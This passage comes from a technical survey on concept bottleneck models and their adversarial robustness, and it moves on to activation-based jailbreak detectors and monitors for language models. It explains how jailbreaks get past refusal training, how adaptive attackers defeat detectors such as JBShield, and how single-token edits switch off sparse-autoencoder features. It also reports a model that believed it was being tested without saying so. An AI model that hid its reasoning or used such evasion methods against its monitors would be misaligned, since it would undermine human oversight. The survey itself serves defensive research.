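Rasheed and colleagues gave their ordinary network exactly the same two-stage architecture as their CBMs, including the layer of 112 numbers between the stages in the bird models, but its training doesn't tie those numbers to concepts. They attacked all the models with PGD under an ℓ∞ budget. They then attacked the adversarially trained versions with Carlini–Wagner, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error, and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary. The table shows which model was the most accurate.

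| Test | Handwritten digits | Birds (CUB) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | Sequential CBM, slightly | Ordinary network |
| PGD, budgets of 0.0005 to 0.001 | not given | Ordinary network |
| PGD, larger budgets | Sequential CBM, 3.67 points above the ordinary network | Sequential CBM, 10.7 points above the ordinary network at 0.005 |
| PGD after adversarial training | Ordinary network, slightly | Ordinary network, by about 9 points |
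| Carlini–Wagner after adversarial training | Joint CBM, except at one setting | Ordinary network |
| DeepFool after adversarial training | Ordinary network at first, sequential CBM above 0.1 | Ordinary network |

At a budget of 0.005 on the birds, the sequential CBM also beat the joint CBM by 9.03 points, so the joint CBM was less than two points ahead of the ordinary network. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that joint training lets fragile features into the concept scores. They also credit the CBM's compression of the picture into a few numbers, but all three models pass 112 numbers to the label head, so the sequential model's lead must come from how it was trained or how well the attack worked on it.

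A budget of 0.005 is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it is 1.3 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, or about a sixth of the usual 8/255. Fischer and Alemi allowed 8 steps on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet, and Sinha and colleagues allowed 51 on CUB. The ordinary network led at even smaller budgets. A change of 0.001 is a quarter of a step, so it would disappear if the attacker saved the picture as an ordinary 8-bit image. A lead at 0.005 also can't be used to predict what happens at 8/255, where undefended networks usually have almost no accuracy left.

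Rasheed and colleagues do not give the attack's pixel scale, number of steps or number of restarts. They also report no checks for gradient masking, so the attack may simply have worked less well on the sequential model.

The reversal after adversarial training matters more to a defender, who would be unlikely to deploy either model without that training. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network adapts better to attacked images because it can learn any features, whereas a CBM is limited to its list of concepts.

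The digit results are less informative about bottlenecks because the list of concepts includes the digit itself. The concept predictor is therefore already a digit classifier, and the label head only has to copy its output. Rasheed and colleagues also added concepts, such as whether the digit contains a closed loop, and measured accuracy under attack after each addition. The joint CBM became more accurate than the sequential one after four additions, but its accuracy then rose and fell without a clear pattern.

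### Why the mathematical argument falls short

Rasheed and colleagues also argue mathematically that a CBM must be less vulnerable than an ordinary network. They use the chain rule to split a CBM's gradient into one factor for each stage, and conclude that the product is smaller than an ordinary network's gradient because the concept predictor filters out irrelevant variation. But they assume this filtering without proving it. The chain rule applies to any network with layers, and gives no reason for either product to be smaller. For example, if the two stages of an ordinary network have slopes of 2 and 3, the whole network has a slope of 6. A concept predictor that has to tell black wings from dark brown ones might need a slope of 10. Even if its label head has a slope of only 1, the CBM then has a slope of 10 and responds more strongly to the input.

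The gradient length they use to measure vulnerability is also unreliable. Doubling every weight and constant in a linear label head doubles the gradient of its scores, but doesn't change any label or make any attack easier. Vulnerability depends roughly on the correct label's lead in score divided by the length of that lead's gradient.

The second part of the argument concerns information. Rasheed and colleagues define the information lost in the bottleneck as

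ΔI = I(X; Y) − I(X; C; Y) = H(Y | X, C) − H(Y | X)

where I(X; C; Y) is their notation for what the picture X and the concepts C together reveal about the label Y. They describe ΔI as the irrelevant information that the concepts filter out. But the concept predictor computes C from X, so anyone who knows X already knows C, and the two terms on the right are equal. ΔI is therefore zero for every such CBM, robust or not. Their own derivation goes on to show that ΔI can never be positive, which does not fit an amount of information filtered out.

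A more useful quantity is I(X; Y) − I(C; Y), which is how much of the input's information about the label the concepts lose. This loss limits the model's accuracy, but it does not measure how easily an attacker can change the information that remains.

### A precedent from information bottlenecks

Researchers had tried to make networks robust through compression before anyone tried it with named concepts. An information bottleneck trains a network to remember as little as possible about the picture while still predicting the label. If Z is the network's internal representation, training minimises

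−I(Z; Y) + β · I(Z; X)

A larger β forces the network to discard more of the picture, but nobody chooses or names what Z keeps. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) introduced a practical way to train such networks and reported that they resisted attacks better than ordinary ones.

Fischer introduced a variant, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), in 2018. It adds random noise to the representation during training and pulls each picture's representation towards an average for its class. Almudévar and colleagues later used much the same method against leakage, with a target for each concept value instead of each class.

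On CIFAR-10, many of the CEB networks that Fischer and Alemi trained were more accurate under ℓ∞ attacks than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept about 46% accuracy. The CEB networks had no adversarial training, and their clean accuracy was about 94% or 95%, compared with 87.3% for the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet, CEB raised one network's accuracy under attack from 0.09% to 17.09%.

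In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021), Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues retested both methods and found signs of gradient masking. On handwritten digits, networks trained with the 2016 method kept more than 10% accuracy under a one-step attack with a budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every picture plain grey, so no classifier should do better than chance (10%). When the researchers ran PGD with a budget of 0.2 and enough random restarts, accuracy fell to zero.

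On CIFAR-10, even some ordinary networks beat the adversarially trained network under PGD with a single start, so that attack was too weak. A stronger mixture of attacks reduced the accuracy of the ordinary networks to 0% and that of the best CEB network to 15.8%.

Korshunova and colleagues concluded that an information bottleneck is not a strong defence by itself. They called the comparison with undefended networks inconclusive because, although some CEB networks were clearly better, the results varied greatly between training runs. They also used a different backbone from Fischer and Alemi, so they did not retest the same networks.

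One experiment used a small artificial task to see what such a bottleneck keeps. Each input has two numbers. The sign of the first always gives the correct label, and its size can be anything up to 10. The sign of the second is right 90% of the time, and its size is never more than 1. An ideal bottleneck would keep only one bit, the sign of the first number, which is also much harder for an attacker to change. Despite the pressure to compress, the trained network used both numbers, so an attacker could cause errors by shifting the second one by 1.

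Later papers still report gains from information bottlenecks. *IB-RAR* (2023) reports them both with and without adversarial training. *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues, 2024) reports that approximating the objective more accurately makes classifiers more robust.

Unlike with these models, people choose what a CBM should keep. But Rasheed and colleagues, like the early work on CEB, report an advantage under PGD without the checks that later reduced CEB's advantage. They cite the information-bottleneck principle to support their argument but do not mention the 2021 re-examination.

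### Controlled changes to generated birds

Zhang and colleagues did not edit pixels directly. They used an image generator that lets them change either a picture's overall appearance or one chosen concept. It works in three steps:

1. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the code z, into a half-finished internal description of a picture.
2. An encoder turns that description into 15 concepts, each stored as a pair of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent".
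3. A decoder turns the concepts back into an internal description, from which the rest of the generator draws the bird.

To make a geometric change, Zhang and colleagues add random noise of limited ℓ2 norm to z before the first step. To flip a concept, they swap the two numbers in its pair after the second step. An ordinary ResNet-50 and a post-hoc CBM built on the same backbone then label the new picture. They count only pictures that both models labelled the same way before the change. The table shows how often the label changed on CUB, with p-values corrected for the number of tests.

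| Change | Ordinary network | CBM | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of length 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0.098 |
| Noise of length 0.1 | 42.2% | 46.6% | 0.086 |
| Noise of length 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0.098 |
| Noise of length 0.5 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 0.098 |
| Noise of length 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.098 |
| 1 concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0.098 |
| 2 concepts flipped | 58.4% | 60.9% | 0.073 |
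| 5 concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.032 |
| 10 concepts flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% | 0.098 |

The CBM changed its label more often in every row, but the gaps are small. Running nine tests also increases the chance of finding a "significant" result by luck. The Holm–Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight and so on. After the correction, only the p-value for five flipped concepts stays below the usual threshold of 0.05.

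The p-values come from five possibly overlapping sets of 200 pictures. They help rule out an unlucky choice of pictures as the cause of the gap, but training both models again could still change it.

A changed label is not always a mistake, because flipping five of the 15 concepts may produce a bird of another species. Zhang and colleagues did not have anyone identify the new birds. The noise tests are a better check on whether a concept layer discards details that its concepts don't name, and the CBM did no better on those tests either. Noise of length 0.5 changed only 3.15 of the 15 concepts on average, yet it changed more of the CBM's labels than five deliberate flips did. It also changed the CBM's own concept scores more. Much of the effect probably came from changes that the generator's 15 concepts do not describe.

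### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Random changes reveal little about the worst case, so Zhang and colleagues also computed guarantees by randomised smoothing, as they did for concept flips. Here they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the code 1,000 times and take the most common label. If that label's share of the votes is p_A and the runner-up's is p_B, no shift of the code shorter than

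R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.10 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.128. Because 1,000 votes only estimate the true shares, Zhang and colleagues use cautious limits that hold with 95% confidence. The model abstains if these limits do not separate the top two labels.

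| Noise σ | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CBM | Average R, ordinary | Average R, CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 97.4% | 0.0228 | 0.0215 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 84.9% | 0.0747 | 0.0672 |
| 0.10 | 81.7% | 77.2% | 0.1034 | 0.0918 |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | 57.1% | 0.1263 | 0.1183 |

More noise gives a larger guarantee but lowers accuracy. The ordinary network had the larger guarantee at every noise level and the higher accuracy at all but the lowest. On CUB, both models' guarantees against concept flips were negligible, averaging at most 0.009 flips, so fewer than one in 100 correctly labelled birds had a guarantee against even one flip.

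The optimised attacks on the whole pipeline had given a different ranking. The CBM kept more accuracy than the ordinary network when the attacker changed the code, but less when the attacker changed the generator's concept values, where it was 11.5 points behind at a budget of 0.01 and three points behind at 0.03. The 11.5-point gap is better evidence than the three-point gap, which could easily be chance because it amounts to six pictures if the test used 200, as the rounding of the figures suggests.

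Smoothing made both models more robust without changing their ranking. At the 0.03 budget, the smoothed CBM kept 33.5% accuracy against changes to the code, and the smoothed ordinary network kept 16.5%. Against changes to the concept values, they kept 55.5% and 58.5% respectively. However, smoothing over concept flips lowered their accuracy on unattacked pictures to 82.5% and 88.5%.

These attack budgets probably use a different norm from the guarantees. The CBM's average guarantee was at least 0.0215 at every noise level, so most attacks of length 0.01 should have failed. Yet an attack on the code with a budget of 0.01 reduced the smoothed CBM to 47% accuracy. The budget presumably limits the change to each number in the code, so the total change can be much longer than 0.01.

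Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck protects against geometric attacks but makes a model more vulnerable to attacks on concepts. Only the optimised attack supports the claim of protection, and gradient masking may explain that result, because the ordinary network did slightly better under random noise and had slightly better guarantees.

### Similar classes and longer concept lists

The second dataset, RIVAL-10, was too easy to reveal a difference between the models. Noise changed at most 0.02% of either model's labels. Both models had the same average guarantee, 0.2463 at σ = 0.10, which is ten times their guarantee at σ = 0.01, apart from rounding. The formula gives this value when nearly all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, so it reflects the number of samples and the noise level rather than a property of either model.

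Zhang and colleagues made the task harder by adding classes that resemble the original ten. With ten similar classes added and noise of length 0.3, the two backbones gave opposite results:

| Backbone | Labels changed, ordinary network | Labels changed, CBM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.01% | 6.10% |
| DenseNet-161 | 6.68% | 9.95% |

One suggestion is that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar, provided the designer chooses the concepts carefully. The DenseNet and CUB results are evidence against this. Many of the 200 species in CUB look alike, and the CBM did slightly worse throughout.

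The number of concepts also seemed to matter. In a test with DenseNet and ten dissimilar classes added, flipping ten of 18 concepts changed 38.38% of the CBM's labels and 35.51% of the ordinary network's. With 27 concepts, ten flips changed fewer of the CBM's labels (10.30%) than of the ordinary network's (14.24%). But the ordinary network does not use a concept vocabulary, so its large improvement shows that the test had become easier. Ten flips are a smaller share of 27 concepts than of 18, and the added concepts may have less effect on the picture.

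All of these CBMs were post-hoc, built on a frozen network trained without concept labels, so they may behave differently from the sequentially trained models that Rasheed and colleagues tested. The images also came from a generator, and real photographs can contain details that the generator never produces.

### Blur, fog and dead pixels

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* compares the two kinds of model on real photographs, without an attacker. Every model receives the same CLIP vectors. The ordinary one, a linear probe, is a linear classifier trained directly on them, while each CBM first turns them into concept scores. The researchers trained the models on clean photographs and tested them on photographs with ten kinds of corruption, including fog, motion blur, random noise and dead pixels. The table gives accuracy at the third of five severity levels.

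| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CUB, clean | CUB, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | 81.4% | 59.1% |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5% | 53.2% | 75.1% | 39.7% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0% | 49.7% | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| DCBM (concepts from image crops) | 69.8% | 45.1% | 75.8% | 35.1% |

The linear probe was the most accurate in every column. Its higher clean accuracy does not explain the whole difference. On CUB, it kept 73% of its clean accuracy under attack, while the three CBMs kept between 46% and 65%. On ImageNet, the label-free and post-hoc CBMs kept about the same share of their clean accuracy as the probe did. Dropping the least stable concepts helped all three CBMs, but they were still less accurate than the probe on both datasets.

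The concept layer sometimes made the damage worse. At the highest severity, the top concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet pictures, depending on the model. DCBM produces 2,048 nearly equal scores and divides each by its normal spread, which magnifies small shifts. In one photograph of a cockatoo, dead pixels lowered the top concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The normal spread of that score is only 0.00003, so the value that reached the label head fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model classified the bird as an American egret. Rasheed and colleagues assume in their gradient argument that a concept layer dampens such changes.

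These corruptions are synthetic, and the experiments use only one backbone. An attacker would also tailor the changes to each model, so the ranking could differ under attack.

### How much of the conflict remains

Zhang and colleagues set out to reconcile two findings. Sinha and colleagues had found that an attacker could easily change a CBM's concepts, while Rasheed and colleagues had found that its labels could be harder to change than an ordinary network's. Zhang and colleagues are right that much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, since an attack can change several of the concepts predicted for a bird without changing its label. Sinha's team also allowed changes 40 times as large as Rasheed's team did, if both studies used the same pixel scale.

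Their explanation doesn't show whether the 10.7-point lead is real, because they did not attack pixels directly or test a sequentially trained CBM. It also cannot explain why the lead changes hands in Rasheed and colleagues' bird results, where the ordinary network leads at the smallest budgets, trails at 0.005 and leads again after adversarial training. All of those figures measure label accuracy under pixel attacks. The re-examination of CEB gives some reason to expect the sequential model's lead to shrink under a stronger attack, but nobody has published that test.

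## Detecting jailbreaks from concepts inside a language model

Unlike the classifiers discussed so far, which pick a label from a fixed list, a language model writes free text. A jailbreak gets it to give help it was trained to refuse, such as help with credit card fraud. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out that a huge number of jailbreaks are possible and that developers learn of one only by finding it in practice. He suggests that being able to look inside models might let people block all jailbreaks systematically.

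Some researchers have tried a modest version of this idea. They build a detector that checks for a few concepts in the model's internal activity while the model processes a prompt, and intervenes if those concepts suggest a jailbreak.

### Why a detector is not a bottleneck

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers (32 in Llama3-8B). Each layer produces a vector of a few thousand numbers for every token. The last token's vector is a convenient summary of the whole prompt because the model uses it to generate the first word of its answer.

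A designer can find concepts in these vectors as in a post-hoc bottleneck, by comparing prompts with and without the concept, or can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and name its features. The detector D then works beside the language model f:

output = a refusal if D(a(x)) = 1, and f(x) otherwise

Here x is the prompt and a(x) is the internal activity it causes. The label head in a CBM receives only the concept scores, whereas the language model f receives the whole prompt, whatever the detector finds. If the detector misses a jailbreak, the attack works as well as it would with no defence. A real bottleneck would have to stand between the prompt and the model, as in CB-LLM or in methods that rewrite the prompt.

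A designer can add a detector to a finished model without retraining it, and the model loses no ability on prompts that pass. The drawback is false alarms on harmless prompts. An attacker has to make the model comply and avoid triggering the detector with the same text.

### How JBShield finds and uses two concepts

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) propose in *JBShield* that jailbreaks work because disguising a harmful request activates a "jailbreak concept" inside the model that pushes it to comply, even though the request still activates the same "toxic concept" as an openly harmful one. Their detector looks for both concepts.

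It finds the two concepts as follows:

1. Take 30 harmful prompts and 30 harmless ones, pair them at random, and subtract one last-token vector from the other in each pair.
2. Find the single direction that accounts for as much of these 30 differences as possible. This is the toxic concept, v_t.
3. Do the same with 30 jailbreak prompts and 30 openly harmful ones to get the jailbreak concept, v_j.
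4. For each concept, use the layer in which the two groups of prompts have the least similar vectors.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues interpret each direction by listing the words that the model associates most strongly with it. On Mistral-7B, the toxic concept gave "caution", "warning" and "disclaimer". The jailbreak concept gave "sure" or "understood" for several kinds of attack, which fits the theory. But it gave "character" and "persona" for role-play prompts, "decode" for encoded requests, and "CHANT" and "plaat" for one automated attack. The jailbreak concept is therefore a different direction for each kind of attack, and some of these directions seem to describe the prompt's format rather than a tendency to comply.

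When a new prompt x arrives, the detector computes two scores:

s_t = cos( e_t(x) − b, v_t )

s_j = cos( e_j(x) − m, v_j )

Here e_t(x) and e_j(x) are the prompt's last-token vectors in the two chosen layers, b is the average vector for harmless prompts, and m is the average for openly harmful ones. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The detector flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. Each threshold is chosen to maximize the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate on the calibration prompts.

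Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, the toxic concept is (1, 0), and the average harmless prompt is at (0.2, 0.1). A prompt at (1.0, 0.7) differs from that average by (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, so its toxic score is 0.8 / 1 = 0.8. In the other layer, suppose the jailbreak concept is (0, 1), the average harmful prompt is at (0.5, 0.5), and the new prompt is at (0.8, 0.9). The difference is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, so the jailbreak score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If both thresholds are 0.6, the detector flags the prompt. An openly harmful request might have a toxic score of 0.8 but a jailbreak score of only 0.1, so the detector would let it pass and leave the model to refuse it.

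The cosine does not depend on how large a difference is. A prompt at (0.28, 0.16) differs from the average harmless prompt by only (0.08, 0.06), yet it also gets a toxic score of 0.8. A prompt very similar to ordinary ones can therefore count as toxic because of a small difference that points towards the toxic concept.

When the detector flags a prompt, the second part of JBShield adds δ_t · v_t to the model's activity in the toxic concept's layer and subtracts δ_j · v_j in the jailbreak concept's layer. The size δ_t is the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts along v_t. If harmful prompts average 5 and harmless ones 2, JBShield adds 3 · v_t. The model then writes its own refusal instead of returning a fixed message. This step leaves the rest of the activity unchanged, so it isn't a bottleneck either.

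### JBShield's detection rates and false alarms

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues tested JBShield on five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They used 32,600 jailbreak prompts from nine attacks, including handwritten prompts from the internet, computer-optimised prompts, role-play, indirect wording, translation and encoding. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from a public dataset. JBShield averaged 95% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.94. Llama Guard, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful text, averaged 62% and 0.75.

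"Accuracy" here seems to mean the share of jailbreaks that a detector catches. Several rival detectors have an accuracy of 0%, but according to the paper, each test had as many harmless prompts as jailbreaks, so a detector that never flagged anything would classify half the prompts correctly.

The paper gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary prompts, but the F1 score allows an estimate. If R is the share of jailbreaks caught and q is the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged, equal numbers of each give

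F1 = 2R / (1 + R + q)

For handwritten jailbreaks on Mistral-7B, R is 0.84 and F1 is 0.86, so q is about 11%. In more than half of the 45 model-attack combinations, R and F1 are both at least 0.97, so q is a few per cent at most.

False alarms were much more common when a harmless request was worded like a jailbreak. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues took 850 role-play jailbreaks and replaced the harmful request in each with a harmless one:

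| Model | Harmless role-play prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 692 (81%) |
| Vicuna-13B | 686 (81%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 79 (9%) |
| Llama3-8B | 57 (7%) |
| Llama2-7B | 23 (3%) |

On Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, the detector was wrong about four of every five prompts, although the paper says that performance "slightly declines". The toxic score on those two models must respond largely to the role-play wording itself, so the high detection rates for role-play jailbreaks are poor evidence that the detector recognises harm.

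Changing the models' activity on flagged prompts reduced the average success rate of the nine attacks from 61% to 2%, according to the paper, though the results in its table average 2.6%. Most of the remaining successes were on Mistral-7B, where one attack still worked 36% of the time and handwritten prompts worked 24% of the time. The average success rate was 12% without the toxic step and 13% without the jailbreak step. The models' scores on a general knowledge test changed by less than 2%, partly because JBShield leaves unflagged prompts alone.

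Zhang, Zhai and colleagues also ran three attacks designed with knowledge of JBShield, each with 50 prompts per model. They report average success rates of 0.4%, 4.0% and 0.4%. The first figure doesn't match their table, which gives an average of 3.6% and a rate of 18% on Vicuna-7B. Jailbreak defences have generally done much worse against attackers who adapt to them than in their original tests, and *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that this is also true of JBShield.

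Derya and Sunar also point out that JBShield assumes the defender knows which kind of attack to expect, because each kind has its own jailbreak concept and its own layer. In the original tests on Mistral-7B, a detector calibrated on one attack was usually more than 84% accurate on another. But for one attack that relies on indirect wording, its F1 score fell below 0.2, mostly because of false alarms. Derya and Sunar propose a successor that needs no examples of jailbreaks. It compares the activity a prompt produces across several of the model's layers with the activity produced by ordinary prompts.

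Another later detector, FrameShield, is designed to catch requests that hide their purpose behind an innocent framing. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) reports that FrameShield improves on JBShield, which it describes as the best earlier detector that needs no further training of the model. In one of the paper's comparisons, JBShield's accuracy on such requests was between 77% and 91%.

### LLMSymGuard and rules over sparse features

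JBShield uses two broad concepts. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, instead look for many narrow ones and combine them with explicit rules. They first called their method ConceptGuard, but it is unrelated to the backdoor defence of the same name. They tested it on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

They built the guardrail in four steps:

1. They ran 1,500 harmful prompts from three public datasets through the model and recorded its activity in the first layer.
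2. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on this activity. Only 473 of the features were active enough to be useful.
3. They sorted these into 339 "junk" features, which respond to punctuation, common words or stock phrases, and 134 "rich" ones, which respond to meaningful content. One rich feature responds to text about crime, police and avoiding capture. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, helped with the labelling.
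4. They set a threshold for each rich feature, such as its average activity plus 2.5 standard deviations, and wrote rules for blocking a prompt based on which features exceed their thresholds.

The best rule blocks a prompt if at least eight rich features fire on the same token. If φᵣ(t) is 1 when feature r fires on token t and 0 otherwise, the rule is

block if Σᵣ φᵣ(t) ≥ 8 for some token t

The test used 250 harmful prompts from another dataset, which GPT-4.1 had reworded as indirect questions, and 250 harmless prompts that GPT-4.1 had written.

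| Rule or comparison | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Every rich feature fires | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any rich feature fires | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least 8 firings in the prompt | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least 10 firings in the prompt | 70.0% | 23.6% |
| At least 8 features on one token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| The model's own refusals | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion parameters) | 39.2% | 0.0% |

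Aswal and Hudelot present the rules for 8 and 10 firings as different methods, but their formulas are the same apart from the cut-off.

The best rule catches twice as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard but also blocks more than a fifth of the harmless ones. Few real prompts are jailbreaks. If one prompt in 100 were harmful, then out of every 10,000 prompts the rule would block 79 harmful ones and about 2,140 harmless ones, so 96% of the blocked prompts would be harmless. The true figures may be worse, because Aswal and Hudelot searched over many thresholds and cut-offs and seem to have picked the best ones using the same 500 prompts. They also report discarding prompts the model refused, which makes the model's own refusals look less effective than they are.

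The SAE learned only from harmful prompts, so its training didn't teach it how they differ from harmless ones. A feature for crime and police will probably also fire on a crime novelist's question. Reading the first layer makes this worse, because early layers mostly capture simple properties of the text.

The concepts are also less readable than promised. Every rich feature responded strongly to several categories of harm, and 131 of the 134 responded to "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". The best rule counts features regardless of their meaning. When it blocks a prompt, a person can look up which eight features fired but can't tell from the rule why that combination is dangerous. Aswal and Hudelot did not test the guardrail against attackers who knew about it.

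GAVEL, a newer project, comes closer to rules that a person could read and discuss. According to SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026), GAVEL looks for small elements such as "create content" and "personal information" in a model's activity and combines them into logical statements. One combination might indicate that somebody is writing a phishing message. The developers want to build a public collection of elements and rules, like those that security teams already share for recognising malicious software. GAVEL is still a research project, and the report gives no detection rates.

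### How easily an attacker can change sparse features

A guardrail built on SAE features needs those features to stay the same when an attacker changes the wording but not the meaning. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested this by allowing an attacker to replace or add a single token. The tests used Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B with existing SAEs of up to 131,000 features. The four datasets contained short texts, mostly 5 to 30 tokens long, and one paired harmful requests with unrelated harmless ones.

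The four scenarios combine two choices. The attacker tries to change either the active features as a group or one chosen feature, and may or may not try to match an unrelated text.

| Scenario | What the attacker wants | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Group, no target | Active features unlike the original ones | Overlap with the original text |
| Group, with a target | Active features like those of an unrelated text | Overlap with the unrelated text |
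| One feature, no target | One of the text's strongest features off, or one of its weakest on | Success rate |
| One feature, with a target | A feature on or off to match the unrelated text | Success rate |

Overlap compares the k most active features of two texts and gives the share they have in common:

overlap = (number of features in both lists) / k

If k is 50 and 12 of the original features are still in the top 50 after the change, the overlap is 24%.

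Changing one token reduced the overlap with the original text to roughly 20% to 30% in untargeted attacks, and nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text in targeted ones. In tests on single features, the attacker could switch more than 60% of the chosen features, and about 90% when trying to turn them off. The attacker failed consistently only when trying to turn on a text's least active features, many of which probably never fire on any text.

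The most serious result for a guardrail is that features are easy to turn off. Someone hiding a harmful request could turn off the features that would reveal it, and a rule that depends on a few features would stop working. A rule that counts many features isn't necessarily safer, since changing one token could also replace most of the active features.

Ordinary rewording had a smaller effect. When Li and colleagues had a language model replace one word with a synonym, the overlap in active features with the original text fell to between 66% and 73%, but none of the individual features they tracked switched on or off. An SAE's strongest features may therefore be stable enough to use with people who are not trying to fool it, even though the full list of active features is not.

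The SAE seems more fragile than the language model. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's own activations to recognise harmful requests. After the one-token changes, the share of harmful requests the probe missed rose by 2.3 percentage points on Gemma2-2B, by 0.8 on Gemma2-9B and not at all on Llama3-8B. The activations still contained the information that a request was harmful, but the SAE represented the request with different features. SAEs set features below a cut-off to zero, so a small change can turn a feature on or off, as with the sparse purifier.

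The attacker was trying to change the SAE's features, not to fool the probe, so the result does not show that a direct probe is the better detector. JBShield also reads directions directly from the model's activations, and it was no longer reliable once attackers targeted it.

Li and colleagues conclude that SAE concepts "might be ill-suited" for monitoring and oversight without further denoising or processing. They say this is not a verdict against SAEs, and suggest using their attacks to find and remove unreliable features. Dropping unstable concepts from CLIP-based bottlenecks worked in a similar way. The study does not measure how often an attacker could get past a complete guardrail. To do so, the attacker's changed prompt would still have to make the model comply. However, a real attacker could change more than one token, and Li and colleagues say more computing power would probably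 have made their attacks stronger.

### Monitors that translate activity into text

Newer tools do not need a fixed list of concepts. In *Circuits Updates* in October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a method for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers as words. The original method averages over many positions in the training text, some of which add a lot of noise. The new version groups similar activity and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it was better than the original at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They present the work as preliminary.

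Natural language autoencoders describe a language model's internal activity in ordinary prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to turn a vector of internal activity into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt vector similar to the original (Anthropic, *natural language autoencoders*). The first descriptions are uninformative, but they improve during training.

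This is a text bottleneck, but it is inside the monitor. The language model still receives the full prompt and answers it as usual.

The descriptions could also leak, as concept scores can. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the vector, not for being true or readable, so the two copies could learn to pass information through odd wording that a human reader would miss or misunderstand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly encourages faithful descriptions. But they found that the descriptions contained real information, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it, and they checked important findings with other methods.

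Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to audit its own models. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, it used their written descriptions to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Success in an audit is weak evidence that the method would catch an attacker's jailbreaks, because audit prompts have not usually been optimised to mislead the monitor.

Anthropic still wants such monitors, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning and the answers may miss more. In Lindsey's view, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is cautious about monitoring in general, warning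 that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

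## Restricting what a language model receives to a description in concepts

Detectors such as JBShield and LLMSymGuard leave the prompt intact. A true bottleneck for text would replace it:

output = f(g(x))

Here g(x) describes the prompt x in a fixed vocabulary, and the language model f receives only that description. A trick in the wording can then work only by changing the description. Existing defences range from deleting one word of the prompt to giving the model a few numbers and multiple-choice answers. Most still give it free text.

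### Deleting the most influential word

ConceptX, which Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, introduced, finds the word in a prompt that most influences the answer. A "concept" here is a word with a lot of meaning, such as a noun or a verb, and not a named property of the whole prompt. ConceptX runs the language model on many versions of the prompt, each with some of these words missing, and compares every answer with the original one. The importance of a word w is

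φ(w) = average similarity with w present − average similarity with w absent

Suppose somebody asks how to pick a lock. If the answers have an average similarity of 0.8 to the original answer when "lock" is present and 0.3 when it is absent, "lock" scores 0.5. If "pick" scores 0.25, the defence deletes "lock" and sends the rest to the model.

Amara and colleagues tried this on Mistral-7B with 1,113 jailbreak prompts from an existing collection:

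| Change to the prompt | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Delete a random word | 38.3% |
| Paraphrase the prompt | 32.8% |
| Replace the top ConceptX word with an antonym | 30.8% |
| Delete the top ConceptX word | 24.2% |
| Delete the word that GPT-4o mini blames | 23.3% |
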